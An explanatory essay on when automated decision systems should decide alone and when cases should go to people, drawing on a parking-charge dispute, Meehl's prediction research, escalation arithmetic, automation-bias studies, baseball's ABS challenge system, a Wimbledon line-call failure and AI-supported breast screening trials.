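# Dividing decisions between automated systems and human judgement

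## What is being balanced, and how to work out which cases a person should see

An automated decision system is software, whether fixed rules or AI, that makes or largely determines a decision about a case. Courts, hospitals, benefit offices, airlines and sports leagues use such systems because they work quickly and treat similar cases the same way. But they also miss facts that a sensible person would act on. An organisation that adopts one therefore has to state the system's limits of autonomy, meaning the cases in which it may act and the actions it may take without a person's approval. Psychologists and engineers have studied where to set those limits since at least the 1950s, and their main results can be understood with only a little arithmetic.

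In one small example, Excel Parking required drivers at a car park in Darlington, in the north of England, to pay within five minutes of entering. Hannah Robinson, who worked in the restaurant above, paid every time she parked there, but she sometimes took longer because the phone signal was poor and she had trouble with the payment app. According to the BBC's *Parking firm pays £10,240 after losing case, again*, she received a letter in February 2024 asking for £11,390, made up of 67 charges of £100, each with a £70 debt collection fee.

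A computer can apply a rule like this using only the entry and payment times, which don't show whether a driver had a bad phone signal. If the system had escalated the case, passing it to a person instead of deciding it, somebody might have looked at why a regular customer kept paying a few minutes late. Robinson began appealing to Excel towards the end of 2022, and its staff could have overridden the system, replacing its decision with their own. The firm insisted on the charges instead, and a district judge dismissed its claim in March 2025. Excel still maintains that its terms were reasonable and that Robinson broke them more than 100 times. Which?'s *Parking fines* explains that the parking industry abandoned the five-minute rule from 17 February 2025 at car parks that use fixed cameras, such as number-plate readers.

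In arbitration, a second person settles a disagreement between the system and the first human decision-maker. This never arose inside Excel, because the firm agreed with its own rule. Fallback is what happens when the system cannot continue or when people know it is wrong. For a car park, it could be as simple as a longer time limit whenever the payment app goes down.

### Consistency and accuracy

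The five-minute rule was consistent, meaning that it gave the same decision in cases that were alike in the relevant respects. Any two drivers who paid at minute six got the same charge. If the purpose was to catch people who do not pay, the rule also gave the wrong decision about Robinson 67 times.

Statisticians separate the two properties by splitting error into two parts. Bias is the average error, in one direction. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on like cases, such as two judges giving one year and seven years for the same crime. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman set out the relation between them for Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

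average squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise here is the standard deviation of the errors, their typical distance from the average error. The equation holds because each error is the bias plus a deviation, and the deviations average to zero, so only the two squared terms remain when the squared errors are averaged.

Suppose officials estimate how many hours of home care an applicant needs each month. Their estimates are right on average, but estimates for the same applicant vary with a standard deviation of 10 hours. Their bias is 0 and their noise is 10, so their average squared error is 0² + 10², or 100. A formula gives every applicant exactly 5 hours too few. Its bias is 5 and its noise is 0, so its average squared error is 25, a quarter of the officials', even though it is always wrong. For applicants whose condition hardly appears in the data behind the formula, it gives 12 hours too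 few, and its average squared error is 144. The formula is as consistent as before, but the officials would do better on these applicants.

An overall average can hide this reversal. If one applicant in ten belongs to the unfamiliar group, using the formula for everybody gives an average error of 36.9, still far below the officials' 100. A manager who looked only at that figure would let the formula decide every case until the unfamiliar group made up about 63% of applicants. Sending just the unfamiliar tenth to officials lowers the overall error only modestly, to 32.5, but lowers the error for that group from 144 to 100. Differences like this between groups of cases are most of the argument for setting limits on a system's autonomy, rather than choosing either people or machines for every case.

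Organisations tend to underestimate their own noise, partly because nobody can see it in a single decision. Kahneman's remedy is a noise audit, in which managers give the same realistic case to several employees who do interchangeable work, ask each for a precise answer, and measure how far the answers differ. The managers don't need to know the correct answer. At one insurance company, executives expected underwriters to vary by about 10%, but the actual figure was about 55%. Rules reduce this variation, though professionals may resent them. US federal judges worked under binding sentencing guidelines for roughly two decades. By Kahneman's account, when the guidelines became advisory in 2005, noise returned to about its earlier level and the judges were happier.

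Software removes this kind of noise almost by construction. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, adds that algorithms can counteract the mental shortcuts that bias human decisions, but may encode discrimination when their inputs, or the outcomes they predict, already reflect it. Such an error repeats in every similar case, but if somebody checks for it, it is easier to find and correct than the scattered errors of many officials.

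### Meehl's finding and the broken leg

Researchers have long tested whether experts do worse than formulas. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared experts' judgement with actuarial rules, meaning rules built on the rates of past outcomes. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, restates the conditions of the comparison, which people often forget. The decision has a small number of possible outcomes, the expert and the rule get the same machine-readable data, and both are judged only on their average performance.

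Meehl concluded that, within those conditions, statistical prediction would never be worse than the expert's. The earliest study he found came from the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who worked with the Illinois parole board in the 1920s. Burgess scored each prisoner 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as whether the man had ever held a job, and added up the points. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared the score with the judgements of two prison psychiatrists. Predictions based on the score were right for 86% of the men classed as unlikely to violate parole, compared with 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists, and for 51% of those classed as likely violators, compared with 30% and 51%. The score also produced a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

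The margins over the better psychiatrist are thin, which is typical of the later evidence too. Recht cites a meta-analysis from 2000 that covered 136 predictions. Mechanical methods beat experts by roughly five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two came within about five points of each other in 48%, and experts were clearly better in under 6%. Recht also cites one from 2006 that covered 48 predictions, of which 52% favoured statistics, 38% were level and 10% favoured experts. Statistical rules therefore usually match or beat experts. Where a rule only matches the expert, the case for using it has to rest on cost, speed or consistency.

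Recht argues that the result follows almost by definition from how the contest is set up. A method that uses only the recorded data must give the same prediction to everyone whose data are identical. Under a squared-error score, the best prediction for that group is the share of its members for whom the outcome occurs. An expert who has no other data and departs from that rate can only add error.

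A person can improve on the system's prediction when they notice a rare, decisive fact that the system does not take into account. These are called broken-leg cases, after Meehl's example of an actuarial table showing that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg, and anyone who knows this will put the chance near zero. Robinson's phone signal was another such fact.

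Meehl accepted that experts can spot such cases, but replied that they also see broken legs that are not there, and that one should count how often they are right when they declare a case to be different. Even an expert who spots every real exception can still be right less often than the table. Imagine 1,000 Fridays, on 10 of which the professor has a broken leg and stays at home. The table predicts a visit every time and is right on 891 Fridays (90% of the other 990). A friend of the professor catches all ten broken legs, but also wrongly suspects a problem on 40 ordinary Fridays and predicts that the professor will stay in. On about 36 of those 40, the professor goes to the cinema as usual. The friend is right on about 869 Fridays, 22 fewer than the table.

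For a yes-or-no decision, overrides improve accuracy only if the person is right in more than half of them. Researchers have counted how often judges are right when they overrule risk scores at bail hearings. Older studies are discouraging. In several of those available by 1954, clinicians had information that the formula lacked, and the formula still did as well or better.

Meehl still did not propose doing away with clinicians, whose expertise he thought indispensable for open-ended questions. Recht warns that rules become outdated as the population changes, and that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades although they lose their value within years. In the home-care example, a bias of 5 can rise towards 12 even if nobody changes the formula. People who routinely defer to software may also lose the expertise they need to notice when it has become outdated.

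### A rule for deciding what to escalate

If people catch some errors and introduce others, it makes sense to send them only the cases where they help. To calculate which cases those are, let *p* be the probability that the system errs on a particular case, *L* the loss from an error, *c* the cost of having a person review the case, and *h* the probability that the reviewer errs.

If the system decides alone, the expected loss is *pL*. If a person reviews the case, the organisation pays *c* for certain and still faces an expected loss of *hL*. Escalation is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *c* + *hL*. Dividing by *L* gives the rule:

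escalate when *p* > *h* + *c*/*L*

Suppose that an error costs £1,000, a review costs £20 and reviewers err 3% of the time. A case is then worth reviewing if the system's chance of error is above 5%, which is the reviewers' 3% plus 2% for the cost of the review (£20 divided by £1,000). If reviewers tend to approve the system's answers without checking them properly, so that they err 10% of the time, the threshold rises to 12%. For a case in which the system has an 8% chance of error, the expected loss is £80 without a review, £50 with a careful reviewer and £120 with a careless one, including the cost of the review.

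Higher stakes lower the threshold, but never below *h*. If an error costs £10,000 and the careful reviewer takes the case, the threshold falls to 3.2%. Even when a decision is serious, passing it to someone who is more likely than the system to get it wrong makes matters worse. People who call for human review of every serious decision assume, often without saying so, that *h* is small.

The rule also needs *p* for each case, and a system's overall error rate is a poor substitute. Take 1,000 cases, of which 900 carry a 1% chance of error and 100 carry a 20% chance. The average is 2.9%, below the threshold, which might suggest that nobody needs to review anything. The expected losses, including the cost of reviews, are as follows:

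| Policy | Reviewers err 3% of the time | Reviewers err 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| System decides all 1,000 cases | £29,000 | £29,000 |
| People review the 100 risky cases | £14,000 | £21,000 |
| People review all 1,000 cases | £50,000 | £120,000 |

Reviewing everything is the worst policy in both columns. Most of the benefit comes from knowing which hundred cases to pull out.

*L* may also depend on the direction of the error. If wrongly refusing a request costs £1,000 and wrongly granting it costs £100, the careful reviewer should see refusals once the chance of error reaches 5%, and grants only once it reaches 23%. Some organisations use a simpler version called approve-only authority, where the system may grant a request alone but only a person may refuse it.

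An earlier version of this rule comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow (1957) let such a machine reject a character instead of guessing, and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings to find the best policy. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), worked out how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states Chow's rule for a yes-or-no question, if a rejection is a fifth as bad as an error, the machine should abstain whenever the probability of "yes" is between 20% and 80%. This is the escalation rule with *h* set to zero, which assumes that whoever takes over the rejected characters always reads them correctly.

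Later researchers dropped that assumption. In "learning to defer", a model trains on the expert's decisions as well as the right answers, and so learns where the expert is reliable. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the approach to Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020). The ideal policy in this approach is to hand a case to the expert when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right, which is the rule above when reviews are free.

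Sometimes it is better to ask a person for information than to hand them the decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes a case in which the model has a patient's vital signs and the expert can obtain the medical history by talking to the patient. The vital signs narrow the answer to two possibilities, and the history settles which one is right. If the model defers to the expert, the vital signs go unused. Asking the expert for the history and feeding it into the model gives the right answer every time. When the model lacks a relevant fact that somebody can write down, adding a box for it to the form may help more than handing over the whole decision.

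### What the rule takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the system's own estimate of *p* is sound. Chow's result also assumes complete knowledge of the relevant probabilities, which real systems lack. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs badly when the estimates are significantly wrong. However, the estimate only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold, so mistaking a 20% risk for a 40% risk doesn't change the decision if both mean escalation.

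A more serious difficulty is that systems can be confidently wrong. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to abstain, which are ambiguity, where a case is a close call between familiar alternatives, and novelty, where a case is unlike anything in the training data. An ordinary probability estimate can flag close calls but may be badly misleading for novel cases, which need a separate check on whether they resemble the training data. Both checks may miss a broken leg, because the recorded data look normal. On paper, Robinson was a clear breach of the terms. An organisation needs a way to send such cases to a person without relying on the system to flag them, such as an appeal by the person affected or a random sample for human inspection.

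An organisation can also use sampling to test the estimates before relying on them. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes that an organisation's experts grade a set of AI outputs by the standards they apply to their own work. The organisation then uses the grades to set a policy for which answers to release and which to escalate, automating as much as possible while keeping the error rate among released answers below a ceiling. This is one form of validation standard, the evidence required before a system may decide alone. Even if the experts find no errors, they need a random sample of about 300 cases to be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to be as confident that it is below 0.1%.

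The rule also assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the system's, which is often false because a blurred scan is hard for both. Reviewers who err on 3% of all cases may err on 15% of those that the system finds difficult. The formula should use the second figure, which would raise the threshold from 5% to 17%. The value of *h* also changes over a working day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity, the share of healthy cases that they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. They propose a system that tracks the reviewer's recent performance and defers to the reviewer less as that performance worsens. It beat standard learning to defer on three tasks, but the experts in those tests were simulated.

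Finally, using the rule requires putting a number on harm. This is easy for a parking charge, but for a night in jail or a missed cancer, choosing *L* is a moral judgement, and people may reasonably disagree about its value by a factor of ten. Recht raises a related objection to averages, which is that the people affected by a decision care more about what happens to them individually than about the average effect. A policy that minimises total loss can still leave the same small group to bear most of the errors.

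### Automation bias

Organisations accept *h* without verifying it more often than any other quantity in the rule, and the system itself can change *h*. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation and have since found it in medicine and office work.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, measured it among 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician chose treatments for nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or several of these at once. The cases were drawn from a pool of 45 based on real patients. The first three came without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned each clinician to one of two versions of an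 AI tool. One version displayed a prediction for every disease, right or wrong. The other withheld its wrong predictions (and a few correct ones, to imitate an imperfect filter) and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table gives the results for the predictions the filter flagged as potentially harmful.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
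| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The drop from 62% to 50% is automation bias. Similar clinicians facing similar patients did worse because of a wrong suggestion. The last column is directly relevant to escalation because it shows what happened when the tool deferred to the clinician. Unneeded treatments returned to their normal level, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as if they had seen the wrong prediction. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some of them took the deferral as a sign that the disease was absent, even though everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it was not. Missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used such tools before and by 13 among those who had not, but the study was too small to test that difference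 properly. It was also an online survey in which the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may account for part of the decline.

A hospital therefore cannot estimate *h* from doctors working without the system. In this experiment, the doctors erred on 38% of decisions without AI and on 45% after the system deferred. The overall difference was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was.

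Estimates of the size of automation bias vary widely. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the result is closer to a worst case than to a forecast for a clinic. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, found automation bias in its purest form in only about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent in that study but seemed to make it more severe.

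Working conditions account for some of this variation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort. An interface that lets a reviewer accept with one click but requires a written reason for every change will raise *h*. *h* may also rise over time. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports experiments in which tools designed for speed were associated with growing reliance, and people who had come to rely on them then missed even obvious errors. A reviewer's error rate measured in the first month of a project may therefore understate the rate at the end of the first year, and the higher rate would favour leaving more cases to the system.

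### Five questions for any arrangement

"Human oversight" covers several different jobs. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, separate handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence, from error detection, in which the person has to notice that an output is wrong and decide whether to override it. Harder still is what they call synergy, where the person intervenes on the bad outputs, leaves the good ones alone, and the pair outperforms either working by itself. A driver who takes the wheel when a warning sounds and a doctor who checks every line of a report need different training, different information and different amounts of time. The same five questions apply to both, and to arrangements as far apart as a strike call in baseball and a decision on bail:

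1. What does the system decide alone, and does that limit follow from an estimate of error in each case or from a fixed list of case types?
2. What goes to a person, and who can send it there: the system, the staff, or the individual whom the decision affects?
3. Who prevails when the person and the system disagree, and who takes over when the system fails?
4. How did anyone test the arrangement, and did the test include the reviewers as they actually work, with the system's output in front of them?
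5. What did it gain and what did it cost, and did the same people receive the gains and bear the costs?

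## Baseball: the umpire calls, the machine rules on appeal

In baseball, a pitcher throws the ball past a batter to a catcher, and an umpire behind the catcher judges every pitch that the batter doesn't swing at. A pitch that passes through the strike zone, an imaginary area above home plate, counts as a strike, and any other counts as a ball. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls give the batter a walk, a free advance to first base. Until 2026, players in Major League Baseball (MLB), the top league in North America, could not appeal these calls, and umpires could eject anyone who argued.

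The umpire still calls every pitch, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can now appeal the call to the Automated Ball-Strike system (ABS), which tracks each pitch with twelve cameras. The player must tap their cap or helmet within about two seconds, without help from teammates or coaches. Under the rules MLB (2025) announced, each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the system confirms the umpire's call. A team with none left gets one more at the start of each extra inning. The system's ruling is final. The scoreboard shows an animation of the pitch, and play resumes after about 15 seconds.

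In the arrangements described so far, software decided first and passed doubtful cases to a person. Baseball nearly reverses this order. The umpire decides first, a player challenges the calls that seem doubtful, and the software settles them.

### Defining a strike

The rulebook's definition of the strike zone was not precise enough for a machine to apply. It defines the zone as a three-dimensional box over home plate, running from just below the batter's kneecap to the midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the trousers, measured as the batter prepares to swing. Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) describe in *Inside Baseball* how MLB spent seven years turning this definition into something cameras could measure.

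MLB began in 2019 with a three-dimensional strike zone, but this produced strikes that looked wrong to players. A curveball that drops through a corner of the zone is a strike under the rulebook, but umpires usually call it a ball. MLB therefore switched to a flat rectangle, first at the front of the plate and later at its midpoint, where the results agreed better with umpires' habits. In 2023 it tried to adjust the zone to each batter's stance, but the tracking system did not measure any point between the hip and the shoulder, so MLB returned to using standing height. It also tested how different upper and lower limits affected strikeouts and walks, because fans wanted more action.

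The final zone is 17 inches wide and extends from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. According to Associated Press' *Robot umpires are coming to MLB. Here's how they work* (2026), MLB measured players' heights between 10 a.m. and noon because people get shorter later in the day.

Wang and colleagues argue that the system is best understood as the rule itself, not an approximation of it. UmpScorecards, a website that grades umpires, took a similar view and adopted the ABS zone as its standard. UmpScorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026) explains that the site's earlier grades used a different zone and penalised umpires only for near-certain errors, so accuracy figures from before and after the change are not comparable.

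Even with a precise definition, the measurement is imperfect. Wang and colleagues cite league figures that put the median tracking error at 0.17 inches, with 99% confidence that an error is below 0.48 inches. The catcher J.T. Realmuto told the Associated Press that umpires especially dislike losing a call by less than a tenth of an inch. At that distance, the cameras could easily be wrong instead of the umpire. MLB treats other disputed plays more cautiously. When officials review video of a runner at a base, they let the original call stand unless the evidence against it is clear and convincing. Calls stood on that basis in 28% of such team challenges in 2026. ABS has no equivalent category, so it always gives a definite answer, even when the pitch is too close to measure reliably.

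Umpires also keep several decisions that ABS cannot reverse, such as whether a batter who stopped mid-swing swung far enough for it to count, and whether to eject someone. They also decide whether a challenge came in time. Defector's *For Now, ABS Makes Good Theater* (2026) describes a game in which an umpire ejected the Minnesota manager after he argued that an opposing pitcher had challenged too late.

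### Why 54% is not the umpires' error rate

Players made 10,557 challenges in the first season, an average of 4.35 a game, and the system overturned 5,686 calls, or 54%. Catchers succeeded in 59% of their challenges, batters in 49% and pitchers, who rarely challenged, in 40%. These figures come from *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026).

Players challenge only when they suspect an error and think it worth the risk, so the challenged calls are a small and unusual sample, and a success rate of 54% doesn't mean that umpires get half their calls wrong. Three weeks into the season, CBS Sports calculated in *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* that players had challenged 2.6% of ball and strike calls. At that success rate, the system had overturned about 1.4% of all calls. This figure understates the umpires' error rate because it leaves out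 the wrong calls that nobody challenged.

Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026), in *Challenge or Pass?*, counted about 355,000 eligible calls over the whole season, or roughly 146 a game. Umpires get about 94% of calls right by UmpScorecards' older measure. If that still roughly holds, they make about nine wrong calls in a typical game, and challenges correct two or three of them.

Comparing umpires by their overturn rates is risky for the same reason. The system overturned 66% of Andy Fletcher's 121 challenged calls and 42% of Jansen Visconti's 102, but the gap partly depends on which calls players chose to challenge. An umpire who makes a few glaring errors can have a higher overturn rate than one who makes many subtle ones.

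### How a limited supply of challenges directs checking

If challenges were unlimited, players would have little reason not to dispute every close call. With only two to lose, they have to consider how likely the umpire is to be wrong and how much the call matters. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues express this as a rule. Let *q* be the probability that the system overturns the call, *G* the number of runs the team can expect to gain from the correction, and *L* the number it can expect to lose later by having one challenge fewer. A player should challenge when *qG* is greater than (1 − *q*)*L*, which can be rearranged as:

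challenge when *q* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

This resembles the escalation rule in the previous section, except that the team pays for the review only if the challenge fails.

Two first-inning calls show the difference that *G* makes. Starling Marte took a called third strike that ended the inning with two teammates on base. Tracking data put the pitch outside the zone, and a correction would have been worth 0.782 runs. A failed challenge would have lost his team 0.090 runs, so challenging was worthwhile if the chance of success was above about 10%, but Marte let the call stand. With nobody on base, Nathaniel Lowe challenged the first pitch he received. A correction there was worth only 0.032 runs, so he needed to be about 73% sure for the challenge to be worthwhile. He succeeded, but a challenge in that situation would usually not be worth the risk.

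Players generally save challenges for important calls. KTVU's *Robot umpires coming to MLB in 2026 under new challenge system* reports that in 2024, players in Triple-A, the highest minor league, challenged 1.6% of first pitches but 8.2% of pitches on a full count, when the next ball or strike ends the batter's turn. Players also accept worse odds when more is at stake. In MLB's 2025 preseason trial, 57% of challenges to first pitches succeeded, compared with 44% on full counts. In the 2026 season, the success rate fell from 61% in the first three innings to 40% in the ninth, when there is usually no later inning to save a challenge for.

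Players may still be too cautious. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues tested their rule on 983 games from the second half of the season. Players following it would have made 6.14 challenges a game instead of 4.59. Their success rate would have been 44% instead of 55%, but the corrections would have been worth 0.536 runs a game instead of 0.452. A team that judges its players by their success rate therefore encourages them to let valuable challenges go. The estimate depends on a model of how accurately players see pitches, and assumes the rest of each game would have unfolded as it did.

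### Which errors remain

Correcting every wrong call in those games would have been worth 1.347 runs a game, so players recovered about a third of the available value. Some of the uncorrected errors came after a team had run out of challenges, but many did not. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, examined calls that were wrong by one to three inches while the affected team still had a challenge. Batters contested only about 19% to 30% of them, and the fielding side contested about 31% to 65%.

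The benefits are uneven as a result. Batting teams recovered 26% of the value available to them, and fielding teams recovered 42%. Catchers have the best view of the pitch, which probably explains part of the gap, although Lee and colleagues could not separate this from other explanations. Willingness to appeal also varies. Tampa Bay's Yandy Díaz came to bat 686 times without making a challenge. An error stands if the person it harms doesn't contest it, as with appeals against insurers' refusals.

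Appeals can also improve uncontested calls if umpires change how they call pitches. Lee and colleagues compared more than four million calls from 2015 to 2026 and found that umpires' effective zone moved towards the ABS zone in 2026, beyond the existing trend. The share of pitches just outside the zone that umpires called strikes fell by between a third and a half, depending on the type of pitch. Star batters' advantage also narrowed. However, MLB introduced the new zone and the challenges together, so the researchers could not determine which caused the change. Individual corrections seem to have had only a brief effect. After an overturned call, umpires tended to shift that edge of their zone during the same game, but the shift was no longer detectable in their next game.

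### Why not let the machine call every pitch?

MLB tried full automation before choosing challenges. During the 2023 Triple-A season, the system called every pitch in half the games, while the other half used umpires and challenges. The league moved Triple-A entirely to challenges in June 2024. Wang and colleagues report a league survey from that year in which 54% of players and coaches preferred challenges, 38% preferred umpires alone and 8% wanted full automation. Among fans, 47% preferred challenges and 23% wanted full automation. MLB's commissioner, Rob Manfred, named the players' strong preference as a key factor in the decision.

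The league's guide, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), gives further reasons against full automation. Fully automated games had more walks and ran longer, and people in baseball still wanted umpires with a feel for the game. Automation would also have ended pitch framing, in which a catcher moves the glove subtly to make a borderline pitch look like a strike. The number of challenges allowed was a compromise to limit interruptions. Games averaged 5.8 challenges when each team was allowed three and 3.9 when each was allowed two, and 71% of surveyed Triple-A fans wanted no more than four.

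The opposing argument, made by Defector, is that if the cameras are accurate enough to overrule the umpire, they could make the call in the first place, and nobody would have to use a challenge to get it right. South Korea's top league has automated every ball and strike call since 2024. The Week's *Big-league robot umpires are set to alter baseball* (2026) quotes a related argument from Vox that making the machine the final authority removes the case for keeping a human, who will not stay independent of it anyway. The shift in umpires' calls that Lee and colleagues found is consistent with the claim that umpires will not stay independent.

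Full automation has the better case on accuracy alone, because it would correct most of the errors that now go uncorrected. The league's point about walks is fairly weak, because the number of walks depends on where the zone is as well as on who applies it. Walks also rose under the challenge system, to 9.9% of batters' turns in the first three weeks of 2026, compared with the usual 8% to 9%. Framing is a matter of taste. Many players admire it, while a critic quoted in CFJC Today's *Robot umpires approved for MLB in 2026 as part of challenge system* considers it cheating. The league sells entertainment, so unlike a court or a hospital, it can reasonably accept some wrong calls in return for a game that players and fans prefer.

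Keeping the umpire also gives baseball a fallback when the cameras fail. In the 2025 preseason trial, they failed to track four of 88,534 pitches. If this happens during a challenge, the umpire's call stands and the team keeps its challenge. If the fault persists, the umpire tells both managers that challenges are suspended, and the game continues as it did before 2026.

### Wimbledon without line judges

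In tennis, Wimbledon let players challenge line calls from 2007 to 2024. In 2025 it replaced its line judges with an electronic system that announces when a ball is out, but a chair umpire remained in charge of each match.

On 6 July 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was playing Sonay Kartal on Centre Court. At 4–4 in the first set, Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning the game when Kartal hit a ball long, but no call came. The chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, stopped play. Gulf News' *Wimbledon apologises to Pavlyuchenkova and Kartal for line-call error* reports that he ordered the players to replay the point even though he had seen the ball land out. Kartal won the game, although Pavlyuchenkova won the match.

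The organisers found that operators had mistakenly switched off the system on part of one side of the court for a whole game. The system missed three calls in that time, two of which Helwerth made himself without knowing it was off. He was supposed to be the fallback, but nobody had told him he was needed, and silence from the system normally meant the ball was in. When he noticed the failure, the replay took precedence over what he had seen.

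Wimbledon apologised to both players and, as Sky Sports reported, removed the operators' ability to switch off ball tracking. That prevents a repeat of the same mistake, but not other failures. Later in the tournament, according to Burges Salmon (2025), the system called a "fault" in the middle of a rally, though the call should apply only to a serve, and the players had to replay that point too.

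## Breast cancer screening: software sorts the scans and radiologists settle disagreements

Breast screening programmes that use AI generally leave the final decision to radiologists and use the software to decide which scans need more of their attention. In baseball, by contrast, the machine makes the final decision on a disputed pitch. Mistakes in screening can also take much longer to discover. It may be years before a missed cancer is discovered, whereas cameras can show within seconds that an umpire was wrong.

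Screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray usually with two views of each breast. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74, and the United Kingdom invites those aged 50 to 70 every three years. Most European programmes use double reading, in which two specialists examine every mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests such as ultrasound or a biopsy. If they disagree, one or more specialists arbitrate. Some British centres also arbitrate when both readers want a recall.

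Screening takes a lot of skilled labour, and each round finds cancer in fewer than 1% of women. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, put the UK's shortage of clinical radiologists at 30% and cite a forecast of 40% by 2028. Health services therefore want to know whether software can do part of the reading without missing more cancers.

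### Why interval cancers are a better test than agreement

The simplest way to test the software is to check whether it agrees with radiologists, but this cannot reveal a cancer that both missed. Researchers therefore also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result but before the next scheduled screening. Some of these tumours grew after the scan, while others were already visible on it. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

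Whether the software looks better or worse than radiologists can depend on which cancers are counted. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's software on mammograms, mostly taken in 2015 and 2016, from 115,973 women at five National Health Service (NHS) screening services. When only the cancers found at that screening are counted, the software's sensitivity (the share of cancers it flagged) was 91.3%. The radiologists as a team score 100% on this measure by definition, so the software looks worse.

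Kelly and colleagues then added the cancers found over the next 39 months, either between screenings or at the following one. The software's sensitivity fell to 54.1%, still higher than the 43.7% of the first radiologist to read each scan. Much of the software's advantage came from detecting cancers that the original readers had missed, and a test of agreement with those readers would have counted these detections as false alarms.

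### Sweden's MASAI trial

The strongest evidence on interval cancers comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. They excluded 19 women from the analysis.

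In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on scans with a score of 8 or more. Radiologists recalled women in the top 1% of risk unless they saw an obvious false alarm (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, 2026).

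So the software alone decided how many people would read each scan, but it could not clear or recall anyone. If a tenth of scans score 10, then 100 women's scans need 110 readings instead of 200, which is 45% fewer. The actual reduction was 44%. The other main results are below. The detection rates come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
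|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, 82 compared with 93. The counts are correct, but they do not show that AI reduced interval cancers. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. If screening were equally good with and without AI, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time.

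The trial was designed to test whether the new method was non-inferior, meaning not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The researchers set this margin at 20%, and the upper limit of 18% falls just inside it. An 18% rise would mean roughly one extra interval cancer for every 3,000 women screened. MASAI therefore supports the claim that radiologists can do 44% less reading without a large increase in interval cancers. This is useful to a programme short of staff, even if the observed reduction in interval cancers turns out to be due to chance.

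The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 compared with 89), large (38 compared with 48) or of more aggressive types (43 compared with 59). These differences are encouraging, but the numbers are small, and Gommers and colleagues present them only as descriptive results.

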